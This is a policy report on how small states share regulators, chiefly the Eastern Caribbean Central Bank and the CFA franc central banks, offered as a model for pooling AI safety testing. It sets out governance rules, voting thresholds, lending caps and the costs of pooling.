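# Shared regulatory institutions among small states as a model for shared AI oversight

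## What is a pooled institution, and why do small states build one?

A pooled institution is a standing body that several states jointly own and that performs a public task each would otherwise perform alone. Small states in the Caribbean, the Pacific and Africa have run such bodies for decades, including central banks, courts, universities, medicine-buying schemes and technical regulators. States join by treaty or agreement, and the founding text sets the body's mandate, meaning its tasks and powers. The reasons for sharing a regulator now apply to artificial intelligence (AI) too. Since 2023 a handful of governments have opened institutes that test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, but most small states lack both the money and the specialists to open their own.

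### Where smallness begins

The most common cutoff for a small state is a population of 1.5 million, but the organisations that use it make exceptions. The World Bank's *Small States Update* (2025) formally defines small states by this cutoff but also applies the term to all 50 members of the bank's Small States Forum, ten of which are slightly above it. The World Bank's *Small States and Small States Forum Members* (2024) lists Botswana and Bahrain, for example, as Forum members but not as Small States. The Commonwealth, an association largely of former British territories, counts 33 small states, "usually" with fewer than 1.5 million people. The Round Table's *Samoa Diary Three* lists five exceptions, including Jamaica with 2.8 million and Papua New Guinea with more than ten million.

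Other population limits for small states are much higher. The Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations, admits countries of up to ten million people, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2020), and its 108 members make up more than half of the UN's membership. Theys notes in a review of academic limits that they range from one million to several tens of millions.

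For a shared institution, a country's size relative to the task probably matters more than any fixed population threshold. A country of three million can easily staff a post office but may struggle to staff an electricity regulator. Quite a few countries of ten million may count as small when the task is testing advanced AI.

The word "pooling" is also used loosely. *Regional Service Delivery among Small Island Developing States of the Pacific* (Dornan and Newton Cain, 2013) separates pooling from two other kinds of regionalism: cooperation, where governments talk and coordinate policies, and integration, where they lower barriers to trade and migration. The paper also describes small states that borrow a larger neighbour's institutions. Three Pacific island states use the US dollar, and Tuvalu buys medicines through the Fijian government's arrangements. Borrowing can be cheap and sensible,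 but it doesn't create a pooled institution, because the borrower owns no part of the body that does the work.

### Why regulation costs a small country more

Much of the cost of a public task is fixed, so it stays the same however few people the task serves. *Public sector reform and capacity building in small island developing states* (Ismail, 2019), a review of research on small administrations, gives the example of a port, which an island needs even if only a few ships call in a short season. Regulation has fixed costs too. Whether a company has thirty thousand customers or thirty million, someone has to draft its licence, check its accounts, judge whether its prices are fair and defend the decision in court.

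The best figures date from 2000–01 and come from *Modelling the Costs of Electricity Regulation* (Domah, Pollitt and Stern, 2002), which collected staff numbers from 60 electricity regulators. Grenada's regulator had 20.6 staff per million people for each sector it oversaw, compared with 2.8 in the United Kingdom. Because Grenada has only about 100,000 people, that amounts to roughly two staff per sector. Grenada was paying a lot per resident for a regulator that had barely enough staff to cover for someone on holiday.

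Poverty does not explain the gap. The median ratio was almost the same in the richer and poorer halves of the sample, and Barbados and the Bahamas, both in the richer half, had ratios of 18.7 and 14.4. There are exceptions (Denmark's ratio was 16.6), and respondents differed over whom they counted as professional staff. Still, Domah and colleagues' plot shows staff per customer clearly falling as the number of customers rises, as expected if fixed costs are large.

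Besides the expense, a small state may find no local specialists at any salary it can afford. Kessides, Noll and Benjamin (2010), in *Regionalising Infrastructure Reform in Developing Countries*, point out that it is fairly easy to find a few competent commissioners to head a regulator, but hard to find the economists, engineers, accountants and lawyers who do the analysis and preserve the agency's knowledge when governments change. Small states often respond by having one agency oversee several industries. This saves money, but the agency knows less about each industry, and if it is captured, the damage is greater than if it oversaw only one.

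Regulators in small states have to deal with large companies. In telecommunications these are typically international firms, and the Digital Regulation Platform's *Competition and regulatory challenges for microstates* (2020) describes them as willing to spend money on winning over the regulator. Kennedy, Garbellini and Monaghan, in *Navigating complexity with scarce resources*, surveyed 13 telecoms regulators in small nations and found that some were unsure whether they had the resources to fight a large case, and that independence is rarely absolute where officials, business owners and ministers meet constantly.

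A regional body can help with this last problem as well as with cost. Kessides and colleagues argue that one government can rewrite its own regulator's rules after an election, but changing a treaty body requires several governments to agree. A wider region also includes more competing interests, which makes it harder for any one company or lobby to dominate.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, a unit for testing AI models costs US$6 million a year to run, plus US$0.2 million for each member it serves. A state that runs the unit alone pays US$6.2 million a year. Eight states that share it pay US$7.6 million in total, or US$0.95 million each.

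Sharing also has costs, because members hold meetings, align their laws and argue about what to test first. If each of *n* members spends US$0.05 million a year on dealing with each of the others, the yearly cost to each member, in millions of dollars, is 6/*n* + 0.2 + 0.05(*n* − 1).

| Members | Testing cost per member (US$ million) | Coordination cost per member (US$ million) | Total per member (US$ million) |
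|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.20 | 0 | 6.20 |
| 2 | 3.20 | 0.05 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 0.15 | 1.85 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 1.30 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.45 |

The total falls quickly at first, is lowest at eleven members, and then rises, so a twelfth member costs the others more in coordination than it saves them in running costs. Pooling is still cheaper than acting alone for any plausible group, because the total would return to 6.2 million only at 120 members.

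But few small states would spend US$6.2 million alone. They would more likely do without testing or read what a larger country publishes. A state might value its own say in testing at 1.2 million a year. If coordination cost nothing, it would join the group of eight for 0.95 million. With coordination costs, membership in a group of any size costs more than 1.2 million, so the state stays out. If four of the eight members leave, the cost to each remaining member rises from 1.30 to 1.85 million, which may lead another to leave.

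Coordination costs are harder to estimate. Dornan and Newton Cain include the work of harmonising policies before a shared service can start, and what a country loses when a national office closes, such as jobs, local contracts and the aid money that paid for them. Those losses fall on a small group of civil servants who have strong reason to object and the connections to be heard, while the gains are spread thinly across the whole population. To stay, each member must benefit overall and believe that the others are not gaining an unfair share.

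### How far states can pool

Pooling comes in degrees, and each step gives the common body more of the work or more of the decision.

The lightest form of pooling is an exchange of information. The Small Nations Regulators Forum, for which Kennedy and colleagues built a library of members' experience, lets regulators compare notes but places no obligations on them.

Shared advice goes a little further, because a common body studies a question and recommends an answer. The West African Telecommunications Regulators Association, founded in 2002, issues guidelines that its members may ignore. But advice can later lead to formal rules. Kessides and colleagues recount that the association approved guidelines in 2005 and the region's ministers adopted directives based on them the next year, though no regional body had the power to enforce the directives.

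Under reliance, a regulator uses another regulator's assessment instead of doing its own, but still makes the final decision. For example, a small state's medicines authority can accept a larger authority's review of a new drug, without running its own laboratory studies, and then decide whether to license the drug. This saves a lot of money because the assessment is the expensive part.

In a shared service, the members hand the work itself to a joint agency. The Pacific's Forum Fisheries Agency registers and monitors fishing vessels for its 17 members, each of which would pay more to do the job alone.

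In the most integrated arrangements, the common body makes binding decisions, as the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank does when it sets monetary policy for all the countries that use its currency. Other arrangements are less integrated. The European Union, for example, often issues a binding rule but leaves each country to write it into national law, and Kessides and colleagues warn that some members will be slow and reluctant under such arrangements. They see advisory bodies as the realistic starting point, but concede that these offer little assurance that members will end up with the same rules.

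### Three problems that pull against each other

Any pooled institution has to stay independent of the governments that own it. Those governments usually choose its leaders and pay its bills, and one of them will eventually dislike a decision. It must also cope with unequal capacity, because only some members can check its work, staff its offices and pay on time. And it will face mandate disputes over what it may do and whether members must accept its decisions. For example, only some members of the Caribbean Court of Justice have accepted it as their final court of appeal.

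Remedies for one of these problems often make another worse. If the founders give a body its own income and its director a long fixed term, so that no minister can cut its funding or sack its director, the staff have less reason to listen to ministers. Dornan and Newton Cain cite an earlier review which found that Pacific regional organisations commonly pursued their own objectives, sometimes against those of their members. Governments find this hard to correct because the staff know more than they do and the governments themselves want different things. Donor money can make it worse, because a body that depends on aid has less need to please its members, and members demand less of a service they regard as free. A government that feels unheard is then more likely to contest the body's mandate.

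Unequal capacity creates a similar problem. Letting the strongest member supply most of the experts and money is the quickest way to improve the work, but the body may soon look like that member's own agency. Reserving posts for every member protects the sense of common ownership but may leave the staff less skilled. Binding decisions help the weakest members most, because they no longer need to repeat the analysis. The strongest member has the most reason to dispute the body's powers, because it gives up a judgement it could have made itself.

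### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, groups them with Japan's and describes three functions: research, work on standards, and cooperation between governments and companies. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is a directorate of a government department. Critics cited by IAPS worry that the institutes duplicate existing standards bodies and that their closeness to the industry may make them less impartial.

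The central activity is model evaluation, the structured testing of an AI model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Evaluators choose a risk, such as help with cyberattacks, and write tasks to represent it. They run the model on those tasks, usually many times, score the results and compare them with the scores of people or other models. The AI Security Institute used such tests to compare open models, whose files anyone can download, with closed models, whose developers keep the files private. On cyber tasks, recent open models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

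How much evaluators can learn depends on their access. The simplest kind is querying, in which they send the model questions or tasks and study its responses, much as a customer would. This needs little equipment and shows what the model does under the conditions tested, but not why. A good result may mean only that the evaluators didn't ask the right question, or that a safety filter hid an ability the model still has.

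Inspecting a model's internals means examining its weights, the numbers set during training, and the activity they produce as the model runs. Researchers can look for signs that a model recognises when it is being tested, or retrain a copy to see whether a suppressed ability returns. These methods are still immature, and they require powerful computers and people with rare training. Inspecting a closed model also requires the developer's consent, as does pre-release access, which means testing a model before the public can use it.

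Few states can assemble all this. In October 2026 the British government said it would invest an additional £120 million ($161 million) in its institute, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. That increase alone is less than £2 per person in Britain, but the same sum would be £1,200 per person in a state of 100,000 people.

Tamsin Deasey-Weinstein helps lead work on AI strategy in the Cayman Islands, a British territory of 89,000 people. In *When the framework doesn't fit*, she considers a standalone AI regulator illogical at that scale and would rather equip existing regulators, starting with the one for financial services. She also sees an advantage in smallness, since every relevant decision-maker fits into one room. Her approach suits the supervision of a bank that uses AI, but the bank's supervisor still depends on whoever was able to test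 the underlying model to know whether it is safe.

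## How does the Eastern Caribbean's shared central bank resist its member governments?

The Eastern Caribbean Central Bank (ECCB) issues one currency, the Eastern Caribbean dollar (EC$), for six independent states and two British territories. The finance ministers of all eight have final authority over the bank, and any of them may at some point want to borrow from it. Yet the exchange rate has stayed at EC$2.70 per US dollar since 1976, and the bank holds foreign reserves worth nearly as much as all the money it has issued. This is partly because the bank's founding treaty lets a few ministers make ordinary decisions but requires all of them to agree to any change in the currency's value. The treaty protects the bank well against any one government but much less well against a majority.

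### A currency that outlived its largest members

The Eastern Caribbean had a common currency before it had a shared central bank. From the early 1950s a colonial currency board issued notes for most of Britain's eastern Caribbean territories, including Trinidad and Tobago, Barbados and what is now Guyana. Trinidad and Guyana left in the 1960s to set up their own central banks. The remaining governments signed a new agreement in 1965 creating the East Caribbean Currency Authority. Barbados, by far the largest of these members, left in the early 1970s.

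The members that left were those that could best afford the fixed costs of their own central bank. Those that stayed had less choice, and none was big enough to dominate the others. The largest today, Saint Lucia, has fewer than 200,000 people. In July 1983, seven governments signed the agreement that turned the shared currency authority into a central bank, and Anguilla joined later. They had no outside guarantor like France, which has backed the central banks of the CFA franc in Africa, so the members back the currency themselves.

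### Ministers above, directors below

Each member has made the 1983 Agreement part of its own law. The ECCB's *Eastern Caribbean Central Bank Agreement Act, 1983* (2016) sets out the text with all amendments up to January 2016. Since then the members have added digital currency to the kinds of money that only the bank may issue.

Article 7 creates the Monetary Council, which has one finance minister from each member. Governor Antoine called the Council the bank's highest decision-making body in his speech *Change in Chairmanship of the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank Monetary Council* (2025). The ministers meet at least twice a year, and their decisions on monetary and credit policy bind the bank. Below them, a Board of Directors made up of the Governor, the Deputy Governor and one director for each government runs the bank. The Governor chairs the Board but votes only to break a tie.

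Five ministers make a quorum, and a simple majority of those present decides. Three ministers out of eight can therefore carry an ordinary matter at a thinly attended meeting. The ECCB's *Communiqué of the 113th Meeting of the Monetary Council* (2026) lists all eight as taking part in July 2026. At full attendance a motion needs five votes, or four if the chair, who has an additional casting vote, is among them. Other decisions need more support:

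| Decision | Who must agree | Votes needed with eight members |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter at a Council meeting | Majority of the ministers present | 3 to 5, depending on attendance |
| Urgent matter without a meeting | Majority of all ministers | 5 |
| Admitting a new member | Two-thirds of all ministers | 6 |
| Closing the bank | Two-thirds of all ministers | 6 |
| Changing the reserve floor | All ministers | 8 |
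| Changing the currency's external value | All ministers and the whole Board | 8, plus the Board |
| Amending the Agreement | Every government, under its own law | 8 |

Oddly, six ministers can close the bank, but it takes all eight to devalue its currency.

The most important protection in the Agreement is probably Article 17's requirement that changes to the exchange rate be unanimous. A government with heavy debts in local currency might gain from a devaluation, but it would have to persuade seven others, including some that would only lose by it. The Council must also arrange "reasonable compensation" for any member that a change harms. Under the procedure in an annex, the bank first calculates the gains and losses on its own assets and on those it manages for governments. Compensation goes initially to governments whose assets have lost value, and the bank may also help finance a wider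 gap between what a country earns and spends abroad. A government that wants a devaluation therefore has to consider the compensation other members could claim.

The same rule makes a justified change very hard. If an economic shock left seven members with an overvalued currency, the eighth could block a devaluation, and the seven would have to cut wages and public spending instead.

### Who can dismiss the Governor?

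The Council appoints the Governor for five years and can renew the term (Article 9). VON Radio's *ECCB Monetary Council reaffirms strength of EC Dollar* (2026) reported that the ministers gave Antoine another five years in February 2026. Dismissing the Governor is much harder. Article 11 allows it if the Governor is convicted of certain crimes or goes bankrupt, or if two-thirds of all Board members find permanent incapacity, serious neglect or misconduct, but not for disagreement over policy.

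The two-thirds rule may require nearly all the directors to agree. The Board has ten members, including the Governor and Deputy Governor. If these two count towards the total but cannot vote, seven of the eight directors have to agree. If they do not count, six are enough. Either way, the ministers cannot begin the process alone, because the finding has to come from the Board.

The Governor is less protected at reappointment. The Agreement sets no special majority for it, so a Governor who wants a second term needs the goodwill of ministers whose requests the bank may have to refuse. The Council also approves the Governor's salary.

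Nobody who sits in a member's legislature can be Governor, Deputy Governor or a director. Civil servants can serve on the Board, and a government may nominate the senior official of its own finance ministry. Directors must consider the interests of all the territories, not only those of the government that nominated them. When the Board discusses a matter that concerns one government, that government can send someone to explain its position, but that person cannot vote (Article 13).

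Under Article 44, the bank "shall be guided solely by technical criteria" and must not discriminate on political grounds. A Governor can cite this rule when one government asks for a favour. The European Union's treaties forbid the European Central Bank to take instructions from governments, but no article does the same for the ECCB. Article 7 requires the ECCB to follow the ministers' collective instructions on monetary and credit policy, so the bank is independent largely because the ministers have to act together to instruct it.

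### How much can a government borrow?

Governments have often financed deficits by making their central banks lend to them, which creates money and tends to drive up prices or drain foreign reserves. The Agreement limits this by requiring the bank to hold a minimum level of reserves and by capping its lending.

Under Article 24, the bank must hold foreign reserves worth at least 60% of the currency in circulation and its other demand liabilities, mainly deposits that banks and governments can withdraw at any time. Only a unanimous Council can change the percentage. If reserves look likely to fall too far, the bank must report the causes and remedies to the ministers, and report again at least every six months until the problem is over.

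The bank has stayed far above this floor. Its backing ratio, the ratio of reserves to liabilities, was 95.85% in September 2014 (ECCB, *Communiqué of the 80th Meeting of the Monetary Council*, 2014) and 98.2% in February 2025 (ECCB, *Communique of the 110th Meeting of the Monetary Council*, 2025). A year later it was 99.5%, and in July 2026 the ECCB reported 97.6%, with reserves of EC$5.9 billion.

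These figures imply demand liabilities of about EC$6.05 billion (5.9 ÷ 0.976) and a legal minimum reserve of about EC$3.63 billion. The amount the bank could lend to governments before reaching this floor depends on where they spend the money. If the bank created the money and all of it stayed in the region, liabilities would grow while reserves stayed the same, and the bank could lend 5.9 ÷ 0.6 − 6.05, or about EC$3.8 billion. If the governments spent it all on imports, the money would come back to the bank in exchange for US dollars. Reserves would shrink, liabilities would end where they began, and the bank could lend 5.9 − 3.63, or about EC$2.3 billion. The floor alone would therefore permit a great deal of lending, so a ratio this close to 100% means that the bank has chosen to lend very little.

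The caps in Article 40 are tighter. They depend on a government's average recurrent revenue, meaning its regular income from taxes and fees, over the three preceding financial years. For a government with average revenue of EC$400 million, they work out as follows:

| Type of lending | Cap | Amount (EC$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary advances during a financial year | 5% of average revenue | 20 |
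| Treasury bills (short-term government debt) held at any one time | 10% of average revenue | 40 |

Together the two come to EC$60 million, or about 55 days of revenue. That helps a treasury through the months before taxes come in, but it cannot pay for years of deficits. Separately, the bank may hold longer-term government securities worth up to 15% of its currency and demand liabilities, a limit of about EC$0.9 billion at present. The article does not divide this limit among the governments, so one government's bonds could in principle take up most of it.

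The ministers can also change the caps. Article 40 requires the Council to review the percentages every year and allows it to vary them for all governments or for a single one. Because no special majority applies, a minister who wants a higher cap needs only two colleagues' votes at a meeting of five, and the article doesn't bar that minister from voting. If the Council doubled both percentages in the example, the government could owe the bank EC$120 million instead of EC$60 million.

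A higher cap does not oblige the bank to lend. Under Article 40 it "may" do so, on terms that the Board sets. A Governor who considered a loan unsound could cite the rule about technical criteria, but the ministers could reply that lending to governments is credit policy, on which their decisions are binding. The Agreement does not settle who would win. If every government wanted to borrow more at once, perhaps after a bad hurricane season, the caps would do little to stop them.

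The ministers have a financial reason to restrain one another. After topping up its general reserve, the bank distributes its profits to the member governments. It shares out income from the foreign reserves in proportion to the currency circulating in each territory, which it can estimate from the territory codes on banknotes. The Government of Anguilla's *Eastern Caribbean Central Bank Agreement (Amendment), 2015* (2015) extended the arrangement to losses, which the governments must now cover within nine months of the end of the financial year. A minister who votes to raise a neighbour's cap therefore accepts part of the risk that the neighbour will not repay.

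The bank also funds itself, so no parliament can withhold its money in an annual budget vote. The ECCB (2025) announced a record profit of EC$126.2 million. But a profitable bank attracts requests for grants. The Council approved grants of EC$25 million in February 2025 and again in July 2026 to support member governments' work on food supplies. The money presumably came from income that those governments would otherwise have received as profit, in which case little was lost. Still, the lending caps do not mention grants, and the ministers who approved the grants represent the governments that benefit.

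So far, member governments have been able to borrow from sources other than the central bank. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lists development lenders, local banks and the regional market for government debt in its 2026 staff report, *Eastern Caribbean Currency Union*. Some members also earn large sums by selling citizenship to foreign investors. The lending rules would face a harder test if several of these sources dried up at once.

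### The struggle over bank supervision

The member governments were slower to give up control over bank closures than over the exchange rate. Running a fixed exchange rate involves few decisions that hurt a particular person, whereas closing a bank hurts its owners, employees and depositors, and in a small territory many of them know the finance minister.

Article 3 empowers the ECCB to regulate banking "on behalf of and in collaboration with" the member governments. The phrase leaves unclear who decides when the ECCB and a member government disagree. For most of the ECCB's history, national banking laws left licensing to each finance minister, while the ECCB inspected the banks and gave advice. It could find a bank unsound, but the minister held the most obvious sanction, the power to revoke the bank's licence.

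In emergencies, however, the Agreement has since 1993 allowed the ECCB to take control of a failing bank. The ECCB must believe that depositors or creditors are under threat, that the bank may be unable to pay its debts, or that its conduct is improper, and also that the financial system of at least one territory is in danger. It can then run the bank, dismiss its directors, restructure it or sell it. Article 5D requires the ECCB to consult the Monetary Council first and follow its directions throughout. The finance minister of the affected territory sits on the Council but has only one of its eight votes.

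The ECCB has used these powers in Antigua and Anguilla. In February 2009 it took over the Bank of Antigua after US authorities accused the bank's owner, Allen Stanford, of fraud and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. It took control of another Antiguan bank, ABI Bank, in July 2011, and of Anguilla's two locally owned banks, the National Bank of Anguilla and the Caribbean Commercial Bank, in August 2013. These takeovers lasted years, and the Anguillian ones were followed by lawsuits in Anguilla and New York on behalf of the banks' offshore subsidiaries.

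The members amended the Agreement in 2013, while the takeovers were going on. The amendment, in force in Saint Lucia from 30 September 2013 (Attorney General's Chambers, 1983), blocks most lawsuits once the ECCB has announced a takeover. Unless a court allows it, creditors, shareholders and depositors cannot sue the failed bank, or sue the ECCB over how it handled the bank, until the ECCB gives up control. The ECCB can lift the block on claims against the failed bank earlier. Blocked claims survive, and the legal deadline for bringing them stops running during the block.

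The 2015 amendment went further by requiring courts to weigh the importance of financial stability and letting the ECCB's actions continue while a judge reviews them. If damages would be an adequate and fair remedy, the court must award them and leave the ECCB's action in place. The bank must also cover its directors' and employees' losses and legal costs from lawsuits over their work.

A good argument for these protections is that a takeover has to happen quickly, and a court order that froze it for a few weeks could set off the bank run that the takeover was meant to prevent. Local owners could also use the courts to get a delay that ministers would not grant. The disadvantage is that depositors may wait years for a remedy against the ECCB, which already has wide legal immunity under Article 50. The one remaining check is that the failed bank's directors can ask the High Court to end the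 ECCB's control if depositors and creditors no longer need it.

Licensing moved to the ECCB through a new Banking Act, which each member had to pass. Grenada passed it in 2015. Mitchell (2016) recounts that Anguilla's chief minister had signed the 2015 amendment on the territory's behalf, but that it still needed a local order to become law there. The Governor of Anguilla assented to the new Banking Act on 18 April 2016. That month, nearly three years after taking control of the two failed Anguillian banks, the ECCB moved their business to a new government-owned bank.

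A minister can therefore no longer protect a local bank simply by refusing to withdraw its licence. But the ECCB's supervisory powers still rest on eight national laws, and updating them takes time. An undated newsletter item, *ECCB urges member states*, reported that three members had passed the latest Banking Amendment Bill, from 2024, and that the ECCB hoped the others would follow by the third quarter of the year. One of the three was Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, whose vote NBC SVG's *Parliament passes key banking amendment bill to the banking act* (2025) dates to March 2025. The members also agreed in 2024 on a regional scheme for deposit insurance, which repays customers when a bank fails. That scheme too required national laws, including the Parliament of Grenada's *Eastern Caribbean Deposit Insurance Corporation Agreement Bill, 2025* (2025), and in spring 2026 the IMF still described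 it as forthcoming.

### Changing the rules, and leaving

An amendment to the Agreement takes effect only when every government has accepted it and changed its own law (Article 55). Even a fairly uncontroversial change, such as the addition of digital currency, can take a long time. Montserrat adopted it in November 2020 through the Government of Montserrat's *Eastern Caribbean Central Bank (Amendment of Schedule) Order, 2020* (2020). The Government of Grenada's *Eastern Caribbean Central Bank (Amendment of Schedule) Order* (2021) followed in July 2021. Dominica published its version, the Government of Dominica's *Eastern Caribbean Central Bank Agreement (Amendment) Order, 2021* (2021), on 28 October, nearly a year after Montserrat. Because one government can block any amendment, the procedure protects the bank from a majority that wants to weaken its powers, but it also lets one government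 hold up a new power that the other seven want the bank to have.

Article 51 provides for arbitration of disputes over what the Agreement means. In a dispute between a government and the bank, or between two governments, each side appoints an arbitrator and the two sides together choose a third, who chairs the tribunal. If a side delays for more than thirty days, the Chief Justice of the Eastern Caribbean's shared supreme court can make the missing appointment, so a government cannot escape a case by refusing to take part. The tribunal decides by majority, and its decision is final.

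The article covers disputes among governments and between a government and the bank. It doesn't obviously cover a dispute between the bank and the Monetary Council, because the Council is part of the bank. If a majority of ministers ordered the Governor to do something the Agreement seemed to forbid, the Governor might have no clear way to bring a case. A government in the minority could still bring one.

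A member can leave by giving twelve months' written notice, and it can withdraw the notice at any time before the year ends (Article 52). The Council, not the departing government, sets the financial settlement and must do so within three months of receiving the notice. The settlement takes account of the banknotes circulating in the territory, the government's debts to the bank and its share of the general reserve. The government remains liable for obligations from its time as a member.

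Leaving is difficult mainly because a member would have to replace its currency. The exit terms themselves are not especially harsh. A territory of 100,000 people would have to build up its own reserves and persuade people to hold a new currency, or adopt the US dollar and lose its share of the bank's profits. It would also have to replace the bank's other services, including handling its payments for jointly purchased medicines. Trinidad, Guyana and Barbados could credibly threaten to leave because they could afford their own central banks. The same threat from today's members is less credible, which probably protects the bank at least as well as the notice period does.

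Closing the bank takes a vote of two-thirds of all the ministers (Article 53). The bank must then pay its creditors, including the holders of its currency, before a second two-thirds vote can release what is left to the governments. A two-thirds majority could therefore close the bank, but could not quickly get its reserves.

### How the bank stands in 2026

Outside assessors rate the currency much higher than the bank's supervision. The IMF (2025) credited the currency union with providing a strong anchor for the economy and linked the high backing ratio to stable reserves, a judgement it repeated in its 2026 report. Reserves were about US$2.1 billion at the end of 2025, enough for four months of imports. In the 2026 report, the IMF also considers the region's external position weaker than it should be, with a current account deficit (the gap between what the members pay and earn abroad)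 of 10.6% of GDP, financed mostly by foreign investment.

The IMF has asked the ECCB for "a more decisive supervisory stance". Bad loans had fallen to 8% of all bank loans in 2025, but only a fifth of banks met the ECCB's benchmark of 5%. The IMF wants the ECCB to make banks set aside the full value of long-unpaid loans, and to demand credible plans with deadlines from any bank that falls short of its capital requirement. The ECCB already has most of the powers it needs to do this, so the criticism is mainly about how firmly it uses them. Being strict is difficult because a ruling can threaten one of a territory's few local banks, and some of these banks lend heavily to their own governments. Regulators in other small states may face the same difficulty.

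The ECCB's mandate extends little beyond banking. National authorities supervise credit unions, which are savings and loan cooperatives, and the IMF finds the quality of their work uneven. Membership in the region's new credit bureau, which collects borrowers' repayment records, is a rough indication of the difference. By July 2026, 25 of the 30 licensed financial institutions had joined, compared with 13 of the 49 credit unions. Supervision is probably not the only reason, since credit unions are often small and may find joining expensive. The IMF also notes that the ECCB has no explicit mandate to monitor risks across the whole financial system and has little detailed data on non-bank institutions. The governments plan a regional standards board for these institutions, but it did not yet exist in April 2026.

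The bank has even less influence over how much its members borrow elsewhere. In 1998 they adopted a common public debt target of 60% of GDP, and they have since postponed the deadline twice, most recently to 2035. Debt was about 75% of GDP at the end of 2025, and the IMF expects only half of the members to meet the target without further effort. Only Grenada has working legal rules that tie its yearly budgets to the target. The IMF recommended that the ministers examine one another's budgets more rigorously in the Monetary Council, with an independent assessment of where each member's debt is heading. The ministers reaffirmed the target, but some saw no present need for binding budget rules, and they wanted any regional oversight to remain collaborative.

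## What do the CFA franc central banks show about outside guarantors and political use?

Unlike the ECCB, the two African central banks that issue CFA francs have relied on France to help back their currencies. The Central Bank of West African States (BCEAO, its French initials) serves Benin, Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea-Bissau, Mali, Niger, Senegal and Togo. The Bank of Central African States (BEAC) serves Cameroon, the Central African Republic, Chad, the Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea and Gabon. Both francs are pegged at 655.957 to the euro.

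Many of the CFA franc countries are not small, even by the Forum of Small States' limit of ten million people. Côte d'Ivoire, Cameroon and Niger each have more than 25 million. Guinea-Bissau, Gabon and Equatorial Guinea are the smallest, with fewer than three million each.

The two banks are still useful comparisons because their members own them jointly and have no central banks of their own. BEAC's statutes (2021) divide its capital of CFA 88 billion equally among the six members, so Cameroon holds no more than Equatorial Guinea. The CFA banks differ from the ECCB in that an outside power has guaranteed their currencies and, in West Africa, the owners have used the bank against fellow members.

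### What France promised and what it received

Under a 1973 agreement, the BCEAO kept part of its foreign reserves in an "operations account" at the French Treasury. If its reserves ran out, the bank could draw on the Treasury without limit to pay people who wanted to exchange CFA francs for French currency. Afronomicslaw, a site on African economic law, calls this a drawing right rather than a true guarantee by the French state. The BCEAO would be borrowing the money, so its members would still owe it.

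In return, the bank had to deposit at least half of its foreign reserves in Paris, according to SenePlus' *Sortie du FCFA, ce que dit le projet de loi français*. France also had representatives, though never a decisive vote, on three bodies. The Direction générale du Trésor, part of the French finance ministry, lists these as the BCEAO's board, its monetary policy committee and the region's banking commission. Central Africa accepted similar terms. BEAC's *Règlement intérieur*, the board rules it adopted in 2007, provides for 14 directors, two from each member and two from France, so the African directors could outvote the French by twelve to two.

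### What the 2019 agreement changed

France and the eight West African governments signed a new agreement in Abidjan on 21 December 2019. The *Accord de coopération* (Assemblée nationale, 2019) keeps the fixed rate and the BCEAO's unlimited access to French money once reserves run out. It abolishes the operations account and ends the terms of the French representatives. The members also planned to rename their currency the eco.

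France kept several ways to watch and influence the bank:

- The BCEAO must regularly send France information about the risk that France is covering (Article 5).
- The union's ministers appoint an independent expert to the monetary policy committee "en concertation" (in consultation) with France (Article 4).
- Any signatory can call a meeting of all of them, in particular to prevent or manage a crisis (Article 6).
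- If average foreign reserves fall to 20% or less of the bank's average demand liabilities, France can appoint a voting member to the committee for as long as the crisis requires (Article 8).

France could therefore gain a vote before it had lent anything. If the BCEAO had demand liabilities of CFA 10,000 billion, France could claim its seat when reserves fell to CFA 2,000 billion, but the bank could not draw on French money until its reserves were gone. The ECCB's 60% floor would require CFA 6,000 billion in reserves for the same liabilities.

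The legal change has been slow. The Assemblée nationale records that the French parliament had approved the agreement by January 2021, but under Article 10 it takes effect only after all nine governments give notice that they have completed their procedures. Benin's Secrétariat général du Gouvernement did not publish a decree reproducing the text until 2024.

None of this applied to Central Africa. BEAC's *Rapport Spécial sur le Contrôle du Compte d'Opérations* for the 2025 financial year shows that the operations account was still open on 31 December 2025 under a convention signed in 2014.

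| | West Africa, 1973 terms | West Africa, 2019 agreement | Central Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to French money | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Reserves held in Paris | At least half | No requirement | Operations account open at the end of 2025 |
| French seats | Board, monetary policy committee, banking commission | None in normal times, one voting seat in a crisis | Two of 14 directors under the 2007 rules |

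France has influence beyond its votes under all three arrangements. Ministers who need the guarantee have good reason to avoid an appointment or policy that France strongly opposes, even if they could outvote France. The 20% line may also affect decisions well before the bank reaches it, because a government that wants to keep France off the committee has to protect the reserves. A shared AI evaluation body could be in a similar position if it depended on a larger country for computing power, or on a developer for pre-release access.

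### Is the guarantee worth its price?

Defenders of the arrangement point to stable prices. In the West African Economic and Monetary Union (UEMOA), whose eight members share the BCEAO as their central bank, inflation was 3.5% in 2024 and 0.0% in 2025, according to the union's *Communiqué de presse de la session ordinaire du Conseil des Ministres* (2026). Neighbouring Ghana, which has its own currency, had inflation above 50% at the end of 2022. Defenders also argue that France's backing makes traders and lenders trust the fixed rate more and lets members manage with smaller reserves.

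These figures are better evidence for a fixed exchange rate than for a guarantor. The ECCB has held its rate since 1976 without a guarantor, while the CFA franc lost half its value against the French franc in January 1994 even though the French guarantee was in force. France promises to help convert the currency at whatever rate is current, but does not promise to keep that rate fixed. French help probably matters most to members that could not build up reserves on the ECCB's scale.

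Critics say the arrangement takes authority away from its members. Under the 1973 terms, members could not freely use half of their own reserves, and France, the former colonial power, sat on the bodies that set their interest rates and supervised their banks. Members still cannot adjust the currency to suit their own economies. *Franc CFA : la farce de mauvais goût de Macron et Ouattara* (2021) calls the reform a farce in bad taste and points out that under the new guarantee convention, signed in December 2020, France lends euros to the BCEAO when reserves run short, just as it did under the old one. The French Sénat similarly found that the revision modernised the arrangement without altering its fundamental features.

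The critics are right that the core of the arrangement survived. But ending compulsory deposits was a real change, because a central bank that chooses where to keep its reserves has more room to bargain with its guarantor.

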